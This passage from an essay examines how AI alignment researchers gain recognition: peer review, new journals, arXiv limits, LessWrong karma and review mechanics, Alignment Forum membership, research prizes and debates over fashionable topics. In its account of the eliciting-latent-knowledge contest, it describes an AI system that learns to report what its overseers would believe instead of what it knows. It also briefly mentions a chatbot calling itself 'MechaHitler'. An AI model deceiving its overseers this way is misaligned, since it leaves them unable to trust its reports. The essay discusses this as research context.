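Krueger also offered a more cynical explanation, that people face less competition when they do not publish properly, because anyone interested in their topic has to come to them. He did not accuse anyone of intending this. One reader doubted that it worked, since anybody can read a forum post, while many journals charge for access. Another pointed out that researchers who post only on a forum can lose recognition, because academics may reuse their ideas without citing them.

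The readers' main disagreement was about time. One had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. He argued that getting results into a machine learning conference could halve some people's useful work, or reduce it further if it changed what they chose to study. Another reader replied that a paper mostly benefits other people, so researchers who think only of their own time and effort will publish too little. Both could be right, since some projects take much more work to write up than others. Krueger's conversations were few and he retold them loosely, so they do not show how common each reason is.

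Academic review makes someone read a paper closely, even if the author is unknown, and pushes authors to find out what others have already done. These benefits are hard to get elsewhere. *Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that some academics regard alignment research as sloppy and prone to reinventing old ideas. Language-processing researchers have made the same complaint about newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *Proceedings of ILIAD* finds substantial truth in many of the criticisms that academics and alignment researchers make of each other.

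Transformer adds that peer review helps scientists earn public trust, and cites a Pew survey in which most American adults were confident that scientists act in the public interest. But the survey was about scientists in general, so it does not show that people would believe a warning about AI more readily if it came from a reviewed paper.

One objection to peer review is that it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. The quality of reviews is also a problem. Reviewing is obligatory and unpaid, and some overworked academics now leave it to ChatGPT.

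For an established researcher, these costs can easily outweigh the benefits, because colleagues will read the preprint anyway. Newcomers have more to gain from publishing in academic venues. One of Krueger's readers noted that people early in their careers struggle to be taken seriously without a record that others can easily evaluate, especially if they have no doctorate.

### Venues founded for alignment

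Several organisations have recently created places to publish alignment work. AAAI (2025), a long-established association of AI researchers, gave alignment a special track at its annual conference, and its 2026 proceedings also include one. The proceedings of the IASEAI conference, on safe and ethical AI, have a wider scope and include a July 2026 paper about which tasks people would like robots to do for them.

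The ILIAD conference aimed more directly at the gap in theoretical work. Its first meeting, in 2024, drew about 120 people, and the organisers published nine workshop papers from it. Publication took more than eight months, twice as long as NeurIPS takes to review thousands of papers. The organisers had randomly assigned each author two papers to review, often outside the author's expertise.

The 2025 conference offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers could sign these summaries and so receive public recognition for work that usually receives none.

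The organisers then set out to found a permanent journal. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) wrote in *An Alignment Journal* that they wanted reviewing for the journal to be "credibly status-accruing". In April 2026, the Alignment Journal published their tentative plan to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per paper. One possible scale started at $100 plus $20 a page, doubled that amount for an excellent review, and then added $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, a standard review delivered in three weeks would earn $600, and an excellent review delivered in two weeks, with the abstract, would earn $1,500.

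Government employees and foreign students on some visas often cannot accept payment for reviewing. Only accepted papers get the abstract and its bonus, so a reviewer who recommends rejection gives up the chance of $300 and public credit. Editors could offset this by judging the quality of reviews strictly. Nobody has yet published evidence on whether paying reviewers improves alignment papers. When the Alignment Journal released its plan, the organisers had not yet paid the 2025 conference's reviewers.

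The journal's later scope statement nearly reverses the preferences of machine learning conferences. The editors want claims that would still matter if a particular model or benchmark disappeared. They will decline benchmark papers and most papers about attacks and defences without review, so they would reject Hanna's benchmark. Her deception study might have a chance, because they welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier models. They also want more negative results, including refutations of published work.

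Soares's kind of paper would have a better chance at this journal than at a conference, since the editors accept conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong". Looser philosophical work might still struggle to get in. When a reader asked about such work, the organisers replied that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal. A journal for work that is hard to judge may therefore have to start with the most easily assessed papers to gain status.

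The organisers have also borrowed status from well-known advisory board members, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the 2026 Fields Medal. Their involvement may reassure established authors, but students take a bigger risk. The journal does not allow authors to publish the same paper elsewhere, so a student who publishes there gives up the chance of a NeurIPS paper and will get little in return if the journal never becomes prestigious.

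At first the editors accepted only invited submissions, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. They also require a preprint that names the authors, so reviewers can easily find out who wrote a paper. The 2017 experiment on anonymity suggests that this will help famous authors and top companies.

### New limits on preprints

Newcomers have depended on arXiv because it gave them a public date and a citable paper without a long review. AI tools have made papers much quicker to write, and arXiv's moderators have struggled to keep up. Boboris (2026) reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold over the same period, according to Avasthi (2026).

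On October 1, 2026, arXiv introduced a temporary limit of two submissions per person per month across all subjects. Papers that moderators reject count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not, as Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out. Total submissions still rose in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

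Few newcomers finish more than two papers a month, so the limit will rarely stop them directly. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns to submit, which an independent researcher working alone cannot do. A rejected paper also uses up half of the month's allowance, and rejection is a real possibility for people who usually write for forums. In the discussion of Krueger's post, readers recalled that moderators had rejected some hastily converted forum posts, while an author who had thoroughly rewritten two others got both accepted.

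Avasthi objects that the limit ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have. A researcher who uses AI tools to get a third good result in one month must wait to post it, and a rival may post first. Judging the quality of submissions instead would have taken even more of the moderators' time.

An earlier change probably matters more for conceptual alignment work. Since late 2025, arXiv's computer science section has generally required review articles and position papers, which argue for a view, to pass peer review elsewhere first. Ordinary research papers are exempt, according to The Decoder. A newcomer who writes an essay on why a popular safety method will fail may have to wait months to post it on arXiv, or else post it on a forum where academics are less likely to cite it.

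### Companies and AI models as authors

AI has also led to a dispute over who can receive credit for a paper. The dispute is most advanced in mathematics. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution by late November 2026. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI, however, signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

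If alignment research adopted these customs, each would affect newcomers differently. A junior employee whose work appeared under a company's name would have no public record of it, which would make it harder to move to a university or nonprofit. Naming a model as the author would create a similar problem for the person who chose the question and checked the answer.

Reserving authorship for humans would protect a newcomer's formal credit, but readers still wouldn't know how much of the work the newcomer did. A paper used to be fairly good evidence that its author could do research. As that evidence weakens, employers may rely more on recommendations from people they know, which would favour applicants who already have contacts in the field.

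## Recognition through online forums and prizes

A newcomer without contacts can still post on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, where people can read and judge their work within minutes. Readers vote on each post and comment, and the votes add up to a score called karma, which is a form of recognition. Each user also has a public karma total for everything they have written, which is a measure of status.

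### How votes turn into attention

LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. One click casts a normal vote, and holding the button down casts a strong one. Votes count for more if the voter has more karma. A LessWrong page by jimrandomh and others gives the full scale, which includes these steps:

| Voter's karma | Points from a normal vote | Points from a strong vote |
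|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

On LessWrong, a strong vote from someone with 10,000 karma counts as much as nine newcomers' votes, because the staff want people who have earned the community's trust to have more say. The Effective Altruism Forum uses a similar system, and its users debated the idea in *Vote power should scale with karma*. One thought the gap between new and established users was too wide, because a couple of heavy downvotes can quickly bury a reasonable comment. Another replied that weighted votes help keep moderation manageable, and that most posts with negative scores deserved them.

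Since 2022, LessWrong users have also been able to vote on whether they agree with a comment without changing the comment's karma or its author's. A reader can therefore reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Some users objected that agreement should count towards ranking, since a correct answer is more worth reading than a wrong one. Others worried that this would reward people for repeating popular opinions. One user predicted that the two scores would usually rise and fall together, which would limit how much the separate vote protects unpopular views. LessWrong introduced agreement votes only for comments, so they did not help a researcher whose post argued for an unpopular conclusion.

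Karma also decides how long a post stays visible. In *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, LessWrong's staff give the formula for ranking recent posts on the front page:

score = karma / (age + b)ᵃ

Older posts sink because the bottom of the fraction grows with age, and the constants a and b set how fast. LessWrong took the formula from the technology site Hacker News, where a was 1.8 and b was two hours, according to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013). LessWrong may use different values, but these are good enough for an example.

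Suppose Hanna, the invented doctoral student, posts an essay at the same time as Viktor, an invented researcher with many established readers. Five people like each essay. Hanna's five readers are all new to the site and give her one point each, for a total of 5. Four of Viktor's readers have more than 1,000 karma and cast normal votes worth two points each. His fifth reader has 10,000 karma and casts a strong vote worth nine, so his essay has 17 points. If nobody else votes, the scores develop as follows:

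| Hours since posting | Hanna's essay (5 points) | Viktor's essay (17 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

If a post needs a score of 0.15 to stay near the top of the list, Hanna's essay stays there for about five hours and Viktor's for nearly twelve. His essay has about seven more hours to attract votes, although just as many people liked hers.

If one of Hanna's five readers had been the person with 10,000 karma and had cast a strong vote, her essay would have had 13 points and stayed up for almost ten hours. She therefore has good reason to write for a few established readers, even if she cares only about how many people see her work.

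By default, LessWrong raises the scores of posts about rationality and about understanding the world. The staff made this change when AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else. Unless readers change their settings, an alignment post therefore needs more votes than a post on those topics to reach the same position. *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* points out that readers see only the title, karma and author in the list of posts before they click or hover. A familiar name can therefore attract readers before they can judge the work for themselves.

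The staff later changed the default list for logged-in users so that the formula picks half of the posts and a recommendation system picks the rest. In early tests, people were 20–30% more likely to click on the recommended posts, but the staff found that this was because the system showed them the most sensational titles. They then set it to draw half of its recommendations from posts more than a year old and only 20% from the past month. This reduced clicks, but it gives readers another chance to find good older work.

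The staff had hoped votes would help the system tell good posts from sensational ones. But people rarely voted, and they voted on sensational posts at least as much as on others. Karma is therefore a doubtful measure of quality even when no high-status voter is involved.

### Curation and the annual review

LessWrong's moderators choose about three posts a week as "curated" and email them to subscribers. The mailing list had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically over half opened the email. A moderator's decision can bring a post far more readers than a handful of strong votes. Moderators choose only posts they expect to stay relevant for years, which rules out most news and announcements.

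Posts get another chance at recognition in an annual review, held long enough after publication for people to see which ideas lasted. Users nominate posts and then debate them for four weeks. Posts with at least one written review go to a final vote, according to LessWrong. The vote is quadratic, meaning that each person has a limited number of points and the points needed to support a post rise with roughly the square of the support. Tripling the support for a post takes about nine times as many points, which gives voters a reason to spread their points over several posts.

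The review is very selective. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports that people wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them. Of these, 209 received a written review and a positive vote total, and the site chose the top 50 for permanent display, fewer than one in a hundred of the year's posts. Exactly 100 people wrote reviews. An author whose post passed the review had therefore usually received a considered judgement from at least one reader, which karma alone does not provide.

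Established users have extra influence here too. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, 363 people voted, and the organisers weighted each person's votes by the strength of that person's strong votes. A participant with 10,000 karma counted three times as much as one with 100. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, won first place and had six posts in the top 50. Voters knew who had written the posts, so it is unclear how much of his success came from their quality and how much from his reputation. In *Are we full of bullshit?*, which launched that review, a user also worried that only very active people would use all their points.

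Some evidence suggests that the extra weight matters less than it might seem. In the review's first year, only people with at least 1,000 karma could vote. The next year, the organisers opened the vote to newer users and compared the results with and without them. They found no major differences in the top ten or the top 40 to 50. New and established users may have agreed because they recognised the same good work, or because the newer ones had learned the community's tastes.

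The annual review can also correct readers' first reactions. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user compared the top 150 posts in a review of the past decade with the posts that had the most karma, adjusted for the site's growth. The correlation was 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match. More than half of the 150 posts were not among the 371 with the most karma. A researcher whose work gets little attention at first may therefore be recognized later, though perhaps too late to help with a job application.

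### Who can join the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum confers status more strictly, through membership. Members can post there without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. The Forum's staff write in *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* that they are likely to offer membership only when several existing members are excited about a person's work. The staff put membership at between 50 and 100 in 2021 and did not expect it to grow quickly.

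The Forum shares its software and user accounts with LessWrong, and everything posted on the Forum also appears on LessWrong. But Forum votes produce a separate score, which LessWrong displays beside ordinary karma, as the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ* explains. Readers can see both how popular a post was in general and how the smaller group of specialists rated it.

In the 2021 post *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher complained that the process for joining the Forum was long and opaque. He had tried several times to become a member. He and Owen Shen had spent months writing opinions on interpretability research and summaries of 70 recent papers. The Forum published the work under his name, but he could not answer comments there because he was not a member. A moderator replied that a colleague had not wanted to decide on an application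 alone, and that the researcher had also bypassed the usual process by contacting a staff member privately.

Another moderator's account suggests that personal recognition helped people become members. He had approved a few old applications before a workshop. He said that applicants who succeeded usually did so because members had promoted their comments, because he knew their names from alignment work he thought was good, or because they had attended an event whose participants the staff wanted to admit. An unknown researcher could use the first route from anywhere, but the other two favoured people who were already visible or could travel.

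The AI Alignment Forum made outside submissions easier in August 2021. According to its *AF Non Member Submission Success*, a non-member's post now appears on LessWrong immediately, and staff decide within three days whether to accept it on the Forum. Non-members whose posts are accepted can join the discussion of their own work, which addresses the researcher's most practical complaint. They still need existing members' support to gain the power to promote other people's posts.

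### What an early vote does

If readers judged each post independently, a few unrepresentative early votes would matter less as more people voted. *Social Influence Bias* (2013), by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor, tested whether people judge independently on a news site where users voted on each other's comments. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments one fake upvote and others one fake downvote, and left the rest alone. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups had to come from the fake votes and not from the quality of the comments.

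The next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect on average, because other users tended to correct them by voting the comment up. Fake upvotes led to more upvotes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but had no clear effect in discussions of economics or information technology.

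The experiment makes it plausible that early upvotes help alignment posts too, but the 25% figure may not apply to them. The effect could be smaller because forum readers might spend half an hour on a long technical argument before voting, and alignment discussions may be more like those about information technology than those about politics. But the fake votes were worth only one point, while a strong vote on LessWrong can be worth 16. An upvote there also moves a post up the list, so it can attract readers even if it does not influence their judgement.

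In the ranking example, a 25% higher score would keep a post near the top for about eleven and a half hours instead of ten. Early luck may have a larger effect on newcomers, because many of their posts start with so few votes that they drop out of view before most people visit the site.

### Do researchers write for high-status readers?

The most serious criticism of the forums is that they encourage researchers to produce what established members call good research. A participant in a LessWrong discussion about feedback described how this could become a cycle. When nobody can measure progress well, high-status researchers decide which work is good. Others gain status by producing that kind of work and sharing those researchers' beliefs, and later judge newcomers by the same standard.

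The participant quoted an experienced researcher who had noticed signs of this. Several times, the researcher had convinced people that one claim was true and that it implied a second, but they still did not believe the second claim, which also tended to be unpopular in the community. He thought that a lot of alignment theory avoided making predictions that anyone could test before very advanced AI arrived. These were one person's impressions, and he was only moderately confident in some of them.

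One reader of Krueger's essay on academic publishing argued that the forums lack machine learning's standards for rejecting weak work, so fashions and famous people may have more influence there. He expected people to seek status by inventing terminology, using impressive mathematics that doesn't support a useful claim, and winning the approval of insiders. But he thought most people in the field cared too much about its purpose to publish something only for their careers if it would draw attention away from better work.

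Researchers outside the AI safety community have studied it more systematically. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and four colleagues analysed its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had formed a single community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and that its recruitment and research strengthened each other.

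For example, they imagined a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums and decides to work on risks from AI. The student takes a job at a technology company and reads safety research on the forums in the evenings. By then, the community has supplied the student's friends, career advice and reading, and it would probably also judge any research the student posted. Someone in that position could have a lot to lose by rejecting the community's main assumptions.

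The analysis supports the idea that the forums pass on values as well as results. But Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study other groups in depth, such as researchers who work on AI's present harms. Physicists and economists also learn from the people who later judge them, so without a comparison it is hard to know whether alignment researchers conform more than others do.

At least one forum vote clearly had little to do with quality. In *What just happened?*, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 admits that he once strongly downvoted a post by Adam Shimi about criticising AI companies. He thinks he did it because he feared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. The vote was anonymous, so Shimi could not have known the reason. The researcher now regards his behaviour as sycophantic and believes that fear of criticising powerful people was widespread.

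He published this criticism on LessWrong itself, as did many of the other critics, so the community does not completely suppress dissent. People may still find it easier to criticise the community in general than a particular person who could hire them. Users with more than 2,000 karma can also moderate comments on their own front-page posts, so a critic has less protection when replying to a well-known author than to a newcomer.

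The forums' main advantage is speed. A researcher can post a half-finished idea in the morning and learn by the evening that someone has found a mistake, while peer review takes months. The Alignment Forum's founders thought this particularly useful in a field that had not yet agreed on how hard its main problem was. Readers can also judge the objections beneath a post, so even a post with misleadingly high karma may come with a good explanation of its flaws. Late comments get less attention, however, because early ones collect votes and stay near the top.

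In late 2017, a writer already known in the LessWrong community published a series of essays under the pseudonym "Conor Moreton". Readers who did not know his identity liked the essays, which some people take as evidence that LessWrong rewards good writing whoever signs it. The case shows that he did not need a familiar name. But he already knew what LessWrong readers enjoyed, and he wrote mostly about thinking and cooperation, where readers can judge an essay partly from their own experience. An outsider with an unfamiliar approach to alignment would find it harder to win recognition. People are also less likely to remember pseudonymous writers who were ignored than one who succeeded.

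A better test would hide the names on a random selection of alignment posts for their first few days and compare their votes with those on other posts. A 2017 experiment on conference reviewers did something similar and found that famous names helped. Nobody seems to have tried this on LessWrong. Until someone does, the strongest evidence for the criticism is the incentive to impress established users. One approving reader with high karma can double the time a newcomer's post stays visible, and membership of the Alignment Forum depends on impressing existing members. How often researchers change their topics or conclusions in response is unknown.

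The participant in the feedback discussion proposed competitions as a partial remedy. Judges would compare two anonymous proposals and decide which handled each possible safety problem better. If the winners gained status, the field would reward the content of researchers' work more than their connections.

### Prizes for alignment research

The first competitions for alignment work were small. In November 2017, Paul Christiano, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev launched the AI Alignment Prize for publicly available work. The first round attracted more than 40 entries, and the organizers split $15,000 among six winners, three times the amount they had planned. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI won the $5,000 first prize for classifying the ways a measure stops working once people aim for it.

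The organisers gave out $20,000 in the fourth round, in the second half of 2018, but received only ten entries. They ended the prize because participation had fallen from round to round, even though the average award per entry had risen from less than $400 to $2,000. Many of the people who had something to submit may have done so in the first round, and a few thousand dollars would not pay for a year of new research.

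Some winners went on to successful careers in the field. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, won awards for work on preventing AI systems from causing unwanted side effects. He published a version of this work at an academic conference in 2020 and later joined Google DeepMind. Caspar Oesterheld, a winner in the first round, later did a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. The prize may have helped them, but they were already doing research good enough to win it. Garrabrant already had a job at MIRI, so the prize added to recognition he already had.

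The Alignment Research Center ran a larger competition in early 2022, on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. For example, an AI system might guard a diamond and predict what the security cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of a camera, the predicted picture will look normal, even though the system may contain information that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train the system to report that information. If people reward answers that look right to them, the system may instead learn to report what they would believe from watching the camera.

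The Center offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a promising training strategy. It received 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem, and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The awards totalled $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal received.

The organisers had found a way to judge strategies that nobody could yet test. They had already published a list of simple strategies, each with a counterexample, a situation in which it would fail. An entrant could show progress by suggesting a strategy that survived the known counterexamples, even if the judges then found a new one. Unknown entrants therefore had a clearer target than they would have had in a forum post, but they had to accept the Center's view of which problem mattered and what counted as failure. The contest fits Ahmed and her colleagues' description of prize competitions as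 one of the ways the community develops and spreads its ideas.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, was for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks could give early warning of problems that grow as models become more capable. Entrants could check their ideas by running models of different sizes, which made the work much more legible. The organisers offered up to $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000, but awarded only eleven third prizes of $5,000 each. The winning tasks became the basis of a joint research paper, which also gave the winners academic recognition.

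Researchers at Google then tried the eleven tasks on a larger model. Performance still got worse with size on only four of them, and on six it fell at first and then recovered. The tasks remained useful for studying how models change, but several did not provide the warning people might have hoped for, so the organisers had been right to hold back the larger prizes. Because the results were easy to check, other people could correct the first impression within months, which would have been much harder with proposals for eliciting latent knowledge.

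A prize can also reward disagreement. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 for essays that might change its views on AI. The two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, and to Quintin Pope's criticism of a well-known argument that AI systems would suddenly become much more capable and stop behaving as intended. The field's largest funder therefore paid people for challenging beliefs that many of its grantees held. But it chose the questions and the judges, so an essay that rejected its whole approach might have had less chance of winning.

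More recently, AI companies have offered prizes themselves. In August 2025, OpenAI announced a $500,000 competition to find undiscovered safety problems in one of its openly available models. Entrants could demonstrate a flaw without contacts or a publication record. The judges came from OpenAI and other leading laboratories. A competition like this can help a newcomer get noticed by possible employers, but it is less suitable for long, uncertain projects such as Hanna's deception study.

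### Whether prizes draw people to a topic

Large prizes elsewhere in science seem to be followed by growth in the topics they honour. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (2021), Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi compared prizewinning topics with similar topics that had not won a prize, using data on more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. In the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics had 40% more papers, 37% more new researchers and 47% more star scientists than the matched topics.

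Research funding did not explain the difference. Growth was stronger when a prize was specific to one discipline, honoured recent work or included money. Alignment competitions usually have all three features, so one might expect them to be especially effective.

But the prizes in that study were mostly established honours for already admired work, while alignment competitions are usually open to anyone and pay for new proposals. Young scientists can take a famous award as a sign that the profession respects a topic, whereas a $5,000 award from a small nonprofit may mean little to a university hiring committee. Prize juries may also be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, and comparing prizewinning topics with similar ones cannot fully rule this out.

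The history of alignment prizes does not show whether they increase research on their topics. Several winners of the AI Alignment Prize worked on agent foundations, whose share of safety papers later shrank. Research on what language models know but do not report has grown since the 2022 competition on that topic, but so has almost all research on language models, particularly after ChatGPT's release that November. Estimating the competition's effect would require comparing its topic with similar alignment problems that had no prize, as Jin and his colleagues did for other sciences.

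## Which research topics gain standing

Researchers notice which topics bring jobs, citations and praise as well as prizes, and some well-known members of the field believe these rewards lead most people to the wrong problems. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued this in his December 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compared the field to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. In his view, most safety researchers were working on easy problems rather than those that might decide whether humanity survives.

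### Why easy problems might attract more people

The argument has four premises:

- People give recognition for progress that they can see.
- Progress is easier to see on tractable problems, meaning those that researchers already know how to work on.
- Researchers move towards recognition, or drop out if they get none.
- The problems that matter most are mostly not the tractable ones.

Most people would agree that visible progress earns credit and that tractable problems produce more of it. Wentworth's explanation of why researchers concentrate on tractable problems works even if nobody cares about credit, so it doesn't imply careerism. Suppose 100 people enter the field, half to work on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year, 60% of those on hard problems and 20% of those on easy ones leave because they have too little to show to keep their funding. After three years, about three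 people remain on hard problems and 26 on easy ones. The share working on hard problems has fallen from a half to a ninth, although nobody changed topic.

Wentworth also thought that many people flinch when they see no way to start on the hard part of alignment, and persuade themselves that an easier problem matters just as much. This is difficult to test, because someone who flinched and someone who honestly changed their mind would give the same reasons.

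The argument depends mainly on the premise that important problems are mostly not tractable. Wentworth largely assumed this in the postmortem and said he was not trying to convince people who disagreed. If the premise is false, the same rewards draw people to useful work.

In *The Median Researcher Problem*, Wentworth argued that a field's best researchers usually can't correct such a drift, because average researchers have the most influence over which ideas spread. He gave the example of a field where most people understand statistics badly, so papers with poor statistics become popular even if the best researchers see the flaws.

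One reader objected that influence was far more concentrated, since a few people publish in the top journals and train many of the students. Another recalled a researcher who knew that the field's methods were shaky but saw no way to succeed without them, which suggests bad incentives rather than ignorance. A third pointed out that average engineers copy the best ones because anyone can see whose machine works. If that is right, average researchers have the most influence where good work is hard to recognise, and alignment seems to be such a field. A fourth reader distrusted any story in which the author's own community is smarter than everyone else.

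### Problems that leaders can and cannot see

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, gave a different reason to avoid popular topics in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow an AI system to be released until the problem appears to be solved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they don't understand.

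For example, suppose a planned system has one legible flaw, which researchers will fix in four years, and one illegible flaw, which they will fix in six. Leaders release the system after four years, and people use it with the illegible flaw for two years. If extra researchers help fix the legible flaw in three years, leaders release the system a year earlier, and people use it with the illegible flaw for three years. But if someone convinces the leaders that the illegible flaw is real, they wait six years and release the system with both flaws fixed. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

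A problem can be legible in this sense even when work on it is not. Most leaders can understand the danger of a deceptive AI system, so deception is a fairly legible problem. But Hanna's study of it would not be legible work, because nobody could easily tell whether she had succeeded. A topic can therefore be popular with leaders and still be a poor choice for a student who needs a paper.

The weakest part of Dai's argument is the assumption that leaders will wait. One reader noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If the leaders in the example would release the system after three years regardless of its flaws, fixing the legible flaw by then does only good. Another reader objected that legibility comes in degrees, and that working on a half-understood problem may be the best way to help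 others understand it.

Dai accepts that work on an illegible problem can be valuable at first, but he thinks it may become harmful once leaders understand that problem while other problems remain hidden. On this view, researchers should then move on. But by then they may have built their reputations on the topic, and the people who can reward them have just learned to value it.

Readers also asked for examples. Dai lists several in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, including the possibility that AI systems will be bad at philosophy when people rely on them for safety research. He also cited a philosopher who considered such problems important but saw little interest in them among AI researchers. That is some evidence of neglect, but a sceptical reader suspected that many neglected problems deserve to be neglected. The same reader argued that most of the philosophy could wait if people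 built AI systems that let humans correct them.

Wentworth thought Dai had missed a worse effect, which is that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones harder to solve. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

### The case for starting with tractable work

Dai reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied that solving a hard problem may require solving an easier one first. People who want to align systems more capable than themselves may first need the skills and knowledge gained from aligning current ones.

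Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI systems, developed this reply in August 2026. He was answering Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, whose history of the field, *What just happened?*, criticised the turn towards practical work. Marks thought a science goes wrong when it skips simple methods. Suppose researchers train a model through debates, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner, and the model improves. The debates may have helped, or the model may have benefited only from the person's judgements, as it would have under RLHF. Researchers can't tell which without studying RLHF first.

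Marks also thought that practical applications reveal which insights are real. People who judge progress by argument alone may fall for intellectual fads, and he suspected that Ngo had done so.

Ngo answered that researchers learn very little by asking only whether a method works. He wanted them to investigate surprising things out of curiosity, as Darwin did with birds and beetles. He praised work on grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. He also thought agent foundations was making important progress that others might take decades to recognise.

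Ngo and Marks disagree less about experiments than about theory. Researchers can easily demonstrate grokking and study it on small models, so Ngo was not defending obscurity for its own sake. Their disagreement is harder to resolve for agent foundations. Marks has good reason to want some test of the field's progress, but a test that present systems can pass may reveal little about much more capable ones. Neither offered a way to settle this.

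### The rise of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is probably the best case for examining how a topic gains standing. Researchers in this field try to work out the steps by which a model turns an input into an output, much as a programmer might reconstruct the source code of a finished program. For example, a language model given the letters ABABA will usually predict B. Researchers found pairs of components that locate an earlier A and identify what came after it. They can test whether these components cause the prediction by altering them and checking whether it changes.

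Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers in 2020 and 2021. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier. Olah and others then moved to Anthropic, where they began studying language models.

Language-processing researchers had been studying the inner workings of language models since at least 2016, and had their own popular workshop from 2018. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe how a second community formed separately. Many of its members came from outside the field because they feared that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, so many language-processing researchers did not know about their work. When the newcomers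 began publishing at conferences, established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old methods.

Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic". The strictest covers only work that identifies causes inside a model, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also mean all interpretability research. The fourth meaning, work by members of the newer community, has little to do with method. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in that community, once classified a technique as mechanistic but not the paper he credited with introducing it.

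They attribute the label's spread largely to millions of dollars in grants from charities connected with effective altruism and to the many students who wanted to work on the topic. Professors who already did similar research so had good reason to adopt the name. Both authors come from the older tradition, which may make them more alert to borrowed ideas than to new ones. But they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and a later review, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), concludes that the clash led both sides to re-examine and combine their methods.

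Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott were harsher in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argued that mechanistic interpretability appeals to mathematically minded people who want neat explanations, and that the views of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders had brought it more attention than its results deserved. They also argued that because a large model takes up terabytes, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of what the model does, including the rare cases in which dangerous failures often occur.

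They also listed past disappointments. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, and those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. But the list includes saliency maps, which Olah wanted to distinguish from his own method. Hendrycks was also judging a rival to an approach he had helped develop, which studies patterns across many neurons.

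### Fashion or a response to results?

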